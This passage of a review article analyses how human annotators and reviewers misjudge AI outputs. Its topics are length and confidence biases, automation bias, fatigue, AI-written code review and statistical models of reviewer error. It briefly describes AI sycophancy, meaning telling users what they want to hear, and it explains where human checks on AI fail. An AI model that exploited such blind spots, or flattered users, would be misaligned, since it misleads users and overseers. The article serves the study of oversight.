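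This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the better documents is associated with length. The estimate is rough because the data are consistent with a Q anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. The rewritten documents may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case L includes some of the effect of quality. Yang and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of length and quality.

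The lawyers had substantial experience, so expertise doesn't seem to remove the preference for length. But twelve people are too few to show whether the preference weakens with seniority.

A strong bias like this looks as if it should help us find the wrong labels, but it helps less than one would expect. We can work out how often a verdict is right from the two percentages above, if we know how often the better answer is also the longer one:

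| Share of pairs where the better answer is longer | Verdicts for the longer answer that are right | Verdicts for the shorter answer that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 14% |
| 50% | 56% | 60% |
| 10% | 12% | 93% |

If length and quality are unrelated, a vote for the longer answer is barely less reliable than a vote for the shorter one. If better answers are usually longer, votes for the shorter answer are the less reliable ones, which is the opposite of what most people would expect from annotators biased toward length. A developer therefore needs gold labels for at least a sample of the pairs to learn how length relates to quality in that material, and the relationship may change with each new model. Knowing how much the answers differ in length doesn't help much either. In the original comparisons, the lawyers did about equally well whether the documents differed by a hundred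 words or by more than a thousand.

### What clinicians reward

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 5,168 comparisons in which a clinician chose between two answers to a medical question and also rated both on several criteria. In 46% of the votes, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 39% they rated it no higher for accuracy.

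Most of these were ties, and when two answers are equally safe, it's reasonable to choose on other grounds. Clinicians rated the chosen answer as more harmful in only 4.0% of votes and as less accurate in 2.1%. These votes are more likely to be mistakes, though a clinician might knowingly accept a slightly less accurate answer that is much clearer. Both percentages may also be too low, because people who already like an answer tend to rate it well on everything.

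Elhassan and colleagues also found that ratings of accuracy and harmlessness explained the clinicians' votes about as well as a group of "surface" features did (scores of 0.55 and 0.59, where higher is better). But the surface group includes the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. A medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is incomplete, and that flaw isn't superficial. The result shows that we can't infer an answer's safety from clinicians' votes, but not that presentation misled the clinicians.

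### Confident answers and answers with references

The evidence for a bias toward confidence is stronger, because workers in the best-known study judged facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) secretly instructed language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. One group of online workers rated the overall quality of the answers, and another marked specific errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error to get gold labels.

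The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

The effect of assertiveness is more useful than the preference for length for locating workers' mistakes, because we know its direction. Workers tend to miss errors in assertive answers and report nonexistent ones in cautious answers. A developer could therefore recheck assertive answers in which workers found nothing wrong and cautious ones in which they found errors. The models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may have changed. The researchers caught errors that the workers missed, but we can't tell whether they knew more or spent more time checking.

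Hosking and colleagues also sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they marked them as factually wrong more often too, even though changing the question doesn't change whether a statement is true. Annotators asked to rate accuracy separately may still let other flaws affect their rating.

References can have a similar effect to a confident tone. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to give credit for long answers and for many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. The questions in the last round were about things that didn't exist. One chatbot, asked what a UNESCO charter had changed, correctly said that the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO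 had made in the same field. The researchers judged the list speculative and misleading, but none of the three evaluators reported a problem.

The study had only three evaluators and reported no error rates, so it can only suggest what to look for. Still, the evaluators were researchers in communication and technology who knew the study was about errors, so general academic training was not enough. Broken references are one of the easier cues to act on because a program can check whether a link works before anyone reads the answer. Oliveira and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people trusted longer explanations more even when they were less accurate.

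### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced part of it to human preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) summarize the result as showing that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose.

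Annotators' preference for answers that agree with the user causes errors only when the user has said something false. To find these errors, a program can pick out conversations in which the user states a belief before asking a question, and a specialist can check whether the belief is true. Developers could also write two versions of a question, one with a false belief and one without, and see whether annotators change their preference between the same two answers. Knowing the subject should help annotators avoid these errors, provided that they don't hold the false belief themselves.

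### Tired and distressed annotators

Annotators may also judge differently after hours of work or a run of disturbing conversations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators under strain come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user over answers that suggest practical help. They have a method for testing this but no data yet.

A short calculation shows why the effect of strain on annotators could matter. If a share *f* of judgments come from annotators under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. If a fifth of judgments are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift, because the errors all favor the comforting answer. Training can also enlarge it.

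Annotators who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent annotators. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and judgments within a team have a correlation of 0.1. Each team then provides as much information as 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 9.6, independent people, and the whole workforce provides as much as about 48. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among people who label preferences.

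The planned pilot wouldn't settle the question. It would look for the comforting style in the outputs of three versions of one AI model, and many things other than tired annotators could produce that style. Testing the central prediction, that annotators prefer the style more as they see more distressing material, requires records that only developers and their contractors have.

Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But the questions and rating forms also changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible explanation. A developer could test for fatigue more cleanly by randomly placing the same pairs near the beginning or end of a shift. If annotators choose differently at the end, the developer can use the time each label was made to decide which ones to collect again.

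### Mistake or taste

Some of these patterns may not be errors. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length, but acknowledges that people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing the influence of length made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences. On questions where annotators favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

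This objection is strong for length but weak for confidence. Hosking's workers were judging whether a statement was false, not which style they liked, and tone has no bearing on whether a statement is false. When a preference depends on a fact, developers can ask about the fact separately and check the answer.

To test whether annotators are wrong to prefer longer answers, researchers could lengthen an answer without adding information. If annotators prefer the padded version, a desire for more information can't be the reason. Some may like a slower pace, so researchers could then point out that the extra text adds nothing and see whether the annotators change their minds. This follows Irving and Askell's idea that the right answer is roughly what people would say once someone had pointed out their biases.

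Wu's experiment suggests that annotators who know which answer they chose may defend it whether or not they still believe in it. It would be better to wait a few weeks and then show them their old choices mixed with other people's, as Chew and colleagues did with the sentence pairs, so that they don't know which are their own.

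## Errors people make when checking an answer an AI has given

An annotator comparing two answers usually starts without knowing which is better. Someone checking an AI's work has already seen an answer, probably believes the system is usually right, and finds that most of what they check is fine. Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how each of these conditions leads people to miss errors, mostly with pilots, radar operators and people who search medical scans.

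### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without paying enough attention to evidence against them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a classic experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that signaled when to respond to an event. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges were always accurate.

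The aid gave no prompt at six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations. Psychologists use the term "omission error" for missing a problem that the machine didn't flag, and "commission error" for following a wrong instruction from it.

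The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Reviewers who say they distrust an AI may therefore still follow it. Despite the errors it caused, the aid was worth having, because it raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

Code reviewers can make omission errors too. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment by Tufano and colleagues in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, in some cases starting from an AI-written review. Those with the AI's review focused on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), they found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

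### Looking for agreement

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits what you already believe. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. A student who guessed "numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and hear that both fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong rule. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later pointed out that testing examples you expect to fit is often sensible. It fails in this case because every set that fits the student's rule also fits the real one.

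Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether something similar happens when people check an AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. For each one, a participant:

1. gave a first estimate of how likely each answer was to be right;
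2. read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the estimate;
3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received six questions from the same AI that were supposed to guide their research.

The AI was right on 75% of the questions, participants with the guidance on 73%, and those without it on 74%. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research in total but would have done about as well by accepting every answer the AI gave.

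Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them distinguish the two a little. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as support for its answer.

Someone who researches an AI's answer and finds no contradiction should become somewhat more confident in it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Confidence should then rise from 75% to 83% when someone finds no contradiction, and fall to 27% when they find one. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 60%, but in the experiment it rose. Participants may have noticed mainly what agreed with the AI, as Recchia and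 colleagues suggest, or they may have overestimated their chances of finding a mistake. The 12 questions that the AI got wrong may also have been unusually hard to research.

The AI's guidance didn't help much with finding mistakes. Specialists judged that only 39% of its suggested questions on those 12 items were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

These results cast some doubt on a more encouraging study from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 of the conversations, all about questions from a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and people who sent none did best. This fits a strategy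 of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting what the AI says.

A person who uses their own answer when they know it, and the AI's when they don't, can score well without checking anything. Suppose they know the answer to 40% of four-choice questions and guess on the rest, so they get 55% right alone. If the AI is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the two together get 40% + 60% × 0.7 = 82%. But the person accepts every mistake the AI makes on the questions they can't answer.

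The evidence for this strategy is only indirect, because people probably also send more messages about harder questions. The strategy also can't explain the results from the other half of Bowman's study, which used long stories that people had no time to read.

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help on two-choice questions, with reviewers who mostly lacked specialist knowledge. They caution that experts, or people using stronger methods such as a debate between AIs, might do better.

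### Searching for rare faults

People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 25% in the second.

A reviewer who watches an AI agent work in real time may have to catch a fault before it disappears, whereas a fault in a finished document stays on the page. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes signals that disappear from scans that a radiologist can look at for as long as they like.

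People miss rare targets even when they can take their time, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

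Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One theory is that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead proposes that they stop paying attention. A minimum checking time might help a reviewer who gives up too early, but it would do little for one who isn't paying attention.

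The prevalence effect may not apply to much AI review, because it seems to depend on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each judgment whether they had been right. Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite. In a study by David Levari and colleagues, people began to call neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rarer. Annotators seldom learn whether they were right, so they may become fussier as an AI improves. Programmers, who hear about some of their mistakes, may be more likely to miss errors as they become rarer, as airport screeners do.

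Planting extra errors makes faults less rare, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this method caught no more cancers than having two people check each scan.

### Telling good from bad, and being willing to object

A reviewer who misses most errors may be unable to recognize them, or may recognize many of them but hesitate to object. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that every item causes some suspicion, that the amount varies along a bell curve, and that faulty items cause more on average. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold.

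Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for faulty and sound items, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. We can calculate both from the share of faulty items the reviewer objects to (H, for hits) and the share of sound items they object to (F, for false alarms):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28.

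Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, provide suitable numbers. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality, and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 valid seeded errors. The experts objected to 44% of the seeded errors and to 10% of the scores that the AI had got right, so:

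- d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13
- c = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72

An unbiased threshold would give a *c* of zero, so these experts were quite reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity, a different threshold would have produced very different catch rates:

| Criterion | Seeded errors caught | Correct scores objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, as measured | 44% | 10% |
| 0 | 71% | 29% |
| −0.72 | 90% | 56% |

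Telling the experts to be stricter would therefore have caught more errors, but it would also have caused many more false alarms. To catch 76% of errors while objecting to only 10% of correct scores, the experts would need to get better at recognizing errors, reaching a d′ of 2.

These figures are rough because they pool 12 experts and many kinds of item. The gold labels came from one researcher who had seen the AI's comments, but the results barely changed when the gold labels were based only on the experts' own first scores. The experts had also scored each video before seeing the AI's view. Ordinary reviewers usually don't do this, so they may well catch less.

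Reluctance to object can be sensible. If 5% of items are faulty, a reviewer with this sensitivity makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold for objecting so high that they catch only about 2% of the faults. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would add more false rejections than it removed false approvals. The neutral threshold is best only if a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. Developers who want reviewers to object more often should tell them how much worse a false approval is.

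In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People who were more skeptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones. They were more accurate overall, but that result also depends on the mix of right and wrong figures in the study.

Four of the seven figures that counted toward accuracy were wrong, so people who objected more readily would tend to score better even if they were no better at recognizing errors. For people with the teaching experts' sensitivity, replacing the experts' high threshold for objecting with a neutral one would raise accuracy on this mix from 64% to 71%. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, the same change would lower accuracy from 88% to 71%. The skeptics may also have been more careful, but accuracy alone can't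 show that. Beck and colleagues knew the attitudes of fewer than half the participants, and the link between attitudes and accuracy is only a correlation.

Some other likely influences made little difference. People who saw three correct figures first were no more trusting afterwards than people who saw three wrong ones, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help. When people had to supply the right figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and their overall accuracy changed little.

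### Near misses

In several studies, people caught obvious errors more often than subtle ones. Dong's experts caught 29% of seeded errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake, they caught only 31%.

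Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found the same pattern in legal classification. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help saw one case where the AI was right and one where it was wrong.

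Wrong advice did the most harm when it suggested a closely related law, such as the one on incitement when the post was hate speech, and the least when it suggested an irrelevant law.

The way the AI presented its advice also mattered a great deal:

| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
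| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, the arguments still favored the wrong law, but people were much better at rejecting it. By these figures, showing people the arguments leads to more right answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. That threshold is uncertain because the difference between 87% and 82% could be due to chance.

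Recchia and colleagues found a weaker result in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older AI model. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73%.

If better AI systems make fewer gross errors, a larger share of their remaining errors will be near misses, and a catch rate measured on an older system will be too high for the newer one. Near misses may also do less harm, as when a teaching score is off by two points rather than four. But in code, a single wrong character can be hard to notice and still cause a serious failure.

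### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey of 239 software practitioners, most said they initially trust code changes written by AI less than those written by people.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for complex passages. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length as on the unlabelled code, which suggests that they didn't read it more closely. The researchers didn't measure whether participants found more faults.

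Outside the laboratory, many AI-written code changes get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such changes in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, AI alone had reviewed about 23%, and a person had taken part in reviewing only about 16%.

That isn't necessarily a sign of special trust in AI. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But 26% of people's comments on the AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% on the human-written changes.

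In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people become less careful with experience, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written changes in those projects fell.

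Yu and colleagues think the reviewers probably became complacent, partly because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would have the same effect, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. All the AI agents in the main comparison received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which is evidence against better code as the explanation. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent handles well and given it more of those.

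### When checking stops paying

Checking takes time, so at some point an AI becomes reliable enough that checking its work isn't worth it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates where this point lies. Suppose a draft contains a fault with probability *q*. If it does, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds the fault with probability 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>, where κ is the average time needed to find one. Fixing a fault during review takes R minutes, and dealing with it later takes *c* minutes (this *c* is unrelated to the criterion above).

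At the start, each minute of checking finds a fault with a probability of about q/κ, and each one found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q is greater than

q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†):

| Drafts with a fault | Best checking time | Share of faults caught | Drafts that still have a fault afterwards |
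|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

A reviewer with no bias would catch 97% of the faults from a poor AI but only 15% of those from a good one. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers have become complacent. As long as checking is worth the effort, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through.

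Trusting the AI too much can waste more time than trusting it too little. If 10% of drafts have a fault but the reviewer thinks only 1% do, they will check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts will still have a fault afterwards. Including later repairs, this wastes about 33 minutes per draft. Overestimating the fault rate by the same factor of ten wastes about 7 minutes.

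The calculation also assumes that the reviewer cares about all the time lost to a missed fault. If someone else deals with most of the consequences and the reviewer counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, the reviewer's threshold rises to 10%, so they will accept unchecked answers from a system that is wrong one time in ten. Checking can also be pointless when the reviewer is unlikely to find the fault. Many of Recchia's participants may have been in this position, since 20 minutes of research rarely exposed a wrong answer about surgery or Lojban.

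Lijo tested part of the model with AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewers checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Reviewers told the true rate let no errors through, while those told it was 3% looked up about seven fewer of the nine available lines, and 22.5% of their briefs still contained an error. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the remaining errors came entirely from checking too little.

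A developer has to check many drafts before knowing when it is safe to stop. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.85%, the developer needs to thoroughly check 352 consecutive drafts of the same kind of work and find no faults.

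## Statistical models and simulations of individual reviewers

Most studies of reviewers report averages over many people and items. To predict whether a particular reviewer will misjudge a particular item, we need a formula with a term for the reviewer and a term for the item. Statisticians have several such formulas, and RLHF already uses the simplest.

### The choice model behind RLHF

To train a reward model on comparisons, developers have to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward r<sub>A</sub> (its quality on some scale) and answer B has reward r<sub>B</sub>, then the chance that an annotator prefers A is

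P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

Here β is the annotator's reliability. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the better answer. The chance of choosing the better answer also depends on how much better it is:

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 55% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% |

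The formula therefore makes a prediction about where errors fall, which is on close pairs.

Developers fit the model using only the pairs of answers and the annotators' choices, adjusting the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible. The standard version gives every annotator the same β. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, warn that this can bias the rewards if annotators differ. Suppose half the votes come from annotators with β = 2 and half from annotators with β = 0.5. Together they choose the better answer 75% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 91% of the time when it is 3. A model with a single β will estimate that the second gap is about twice the first, when it is three times as large.

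Developers can instead fit a separate β for each annotator, but the annotator's choices determine only the product of β and the gap. An annotator who picks the better answer 88% of the time might have β = 2 if the gap is 1, or β = 1 if the gap is 2. If two annotators judge the same pairs, we can still compare their βs. One who is right 88% of the time has four times the β of one who is right 62% of the time.

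More seriously, no positive β can represent a systematic error. If A is the worse answer, r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> is negative, so the exponential is greater than 1, the denominator is greater than 2, and the chance of choosing A is below 50%. For an unreliable annotator, that chance gets close to 50% but never reaches it. In this model, enough independent votes will always correct the mistakes.

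Real annotators can do worse than chance. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time on the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time once the weaker document was longer. To fit those figures, β times the quality gap would have to be 0.86 for the original pairs and −0.25 for the rewritten ones. A negative β wouldn't fit both, because it describes someone who tends to prefer the worse document in every pair.

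The fitting procedure does not detect systematic human errors. If 56 of 100 votes go to a longer, weaker document, the best fit gives that document the higher reward, by ln(56/44) = 0.24. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula and has the same problem.

### A table of error rates for each reviewer

A single number can't distinguish a reviewer who approves too much from one who rejects too much. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave each person a table instead. For every possible right answer, the table holds the chance of each answer the person might give. Here are two imaginary code reviewers:

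| | Lenient reviewer approves | Careful reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sound change | 98% | 95% |
| Faulty change | 50% | 5% |

This model can express some systematic errors. For example, if a reviewer approved 80% of faulty changes, the wrong verdict would be more likely than the right one for that whole category.

With gold labels, we can fill in the table by counting. Dawid and Skene were working with patient records for which nobody knew the true answers, so they estimated the answers and the error rates together. The procedure alternates between two steps, which Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* software also describes:

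1. Start with a guess at the right answers, such as each answer's share of the votes.
2. Treat those guesses as correct for now, and work out each reviewer's table from them.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the current estimate is that 20% of changes are faulty. Two lenient reviewers approve a change and the careful one rejects it. In step 3 we compare two products:

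- faulty: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- sound: 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0384

The chance that the change is faulty is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.0384) = 55%, even though the majority approved it. In the next round of step 2, this change counts as 0.55 of a false approval for each lenient reviewer.

It may seem impossible to learn error rates without any right answers, but the reviewers' agreement contains the information, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. Take three reviewers who are right with probability p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>, whether the item is sound or faulty. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which works out as

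2 × agreement − 1 = (2p<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2p<sub>2</sub> − 1)

If reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with reviewer 3 on 74%, the three products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. One solution is that reviewers 1 and 2 are each right 90% of the time and reviewer 3 is right 80% of the time. With only two reviewers, we would have one equation and two unknowns, so we couldn't solve for their accuracies.

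But accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% fit the same figures exactly. We can't tell from the votes whether the reviewers are usually right or usually wrong, so we have to assume that they are usually right. This assumption can be false for a whole category of cases. If every annotator mistakes sarcasm for abuse, the procedure will classify the sarcastic posts as abusive and estimate that the annotators are accurate.

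The table also treats all faulty changes alike. Before anyone has voted, it gives a reviewer the same chance of missing an obvious bug as a subtle one.

### Ability and difficulty

Designers of school and university tests have long separated a person's ability from a question's difficulty, with a family of methods called item response theory. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed,

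P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Someone with an ability of 1 gets a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time and a question of difficulty 3 right 12% of the time. A misleading two-choice question, which most people get wrong, has a high difficulty. The sum that Chew and colleagues fitted to the sentence-pair labels has the same structure, plus a term for the occasion.

Testers have an answer key, but developers usually don't. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, built a version that works without one. They called it GLAD. If *a* is the labeler's ability and *d* is the item's difficulty,

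P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a/d))

The input is again just a set of votes. The fitting procedure resembles Dawid and Skene's, except that step 2 adjusts the abilities and difficulties. If developers have some gold labels, they can hold those answers fixed, which improves the other estimates.

A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows why difficulty matters. Fifty labelers classified 1,000 images, half of them hard. Everyone was always right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The share of images that each method got wrong was:

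| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.2% |
| Dawid and Skene's tables | 8.4% |
| GLAD | 4.5% |

(The paper gives the ratio of good labelers to bad as 25 to 1, but it must be the other way round. A majority that included 48 good labelers would almost never be wrong.)

Across all the images, the good labelers were right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%, so one good labeler's vote should count about as much as the votes of three bad labelers. But on the hard images, where the votes differ, it should count as much as the votes of about 18. A method that ignores difficulty gives the few good labelers too little weight on the images where they are most needed.

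GLAD's advantage over the majority vote was smaller with real people. Online workers judged whether 160 photographs showed a smile of real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. Two certified experts supplied the labels treated as correct. GLAD was right on 78% of the photographs and the majority vote on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Labeling every smile insincere would have been right on 64%.

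Each photograph had about 22 labels. If the workers' mistakes had been mostly random, that many votes should have removed nearly all of them, so the workers probably made many of the same mistakes. The task is hard even for experts, so some of the gold labels may also be wrong.

GLAD can't represent such shared errors, in which an item fools competent people, because it uses essentially the same formula as RLHF. Ability replaces β, and the item's easiness replaces the reward gap. As an item gets harder, a competent labeler's chance of being right therefore falls toward 50% but never below it. GLAD can detect labelers with negative ability, who are wrong more often than right on every item, and reverse their votes.

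Rasch's formula and GLAD also assume that greater ability helps on every item, so neither can fit the chess positions where stronger players blundered more often. Allan Birnbaum's later version of Rasch's formula adds a number for how strongly each item separates people of high and low ability. If that number is negative, people with more ability do worse on the item. Test designers usually take a negative value as a sign that the item or its answer key is faulty, but a developer may be able to use it to identify items that should not go to the most senior reviewer.

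### Reliability that depends on the item

GLAD estimates an item's difficulty from votes on that item, so it can't predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has judged. To predict errors on new items, we need to relate errors to features that are visible beforehand. We also need to allow for reviewers who are good at different things, such as a lawyer who can check a contract but not a drug dose.

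Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, proposed a model in which each annotator's accuracy varies with the item. For RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which β depends on the type of request or on the annotator's background. A simple model of this kind gives each reviewer a general level of skill and a weight for each feature of the item:

log-odds of a right judgment = skill + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

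If the total is negative, the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, so this model can express a systematic error on a particular kind of item. For the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, we could use a single feature, which is +1 if the excellent document is the longer one and −1 if it is the shorter. A skill of 0.30 and a weight of 0.56 then give 70.3% and 43.7%, the two observed rates. (Two numbers can always fit two rates, so this illustrates the model and doesn't test it.)

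We could estimate how much weight reviewers gave to length only because the researchers knew which document was meant to be better. With only the votes, we couldn't have told whether reviewers were biased toward longer documents or those documents really were better.

The model also needs a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to know how often one reviewer approves faulty work in one subject, to within about 10 percentage points. If the true rate is around 20%, this takes about 64 faulty items with gold labels. If one item in ten is faulty, the reviewer has to judge about 640 items in that subject, or 6,400 to cover ten subjects.

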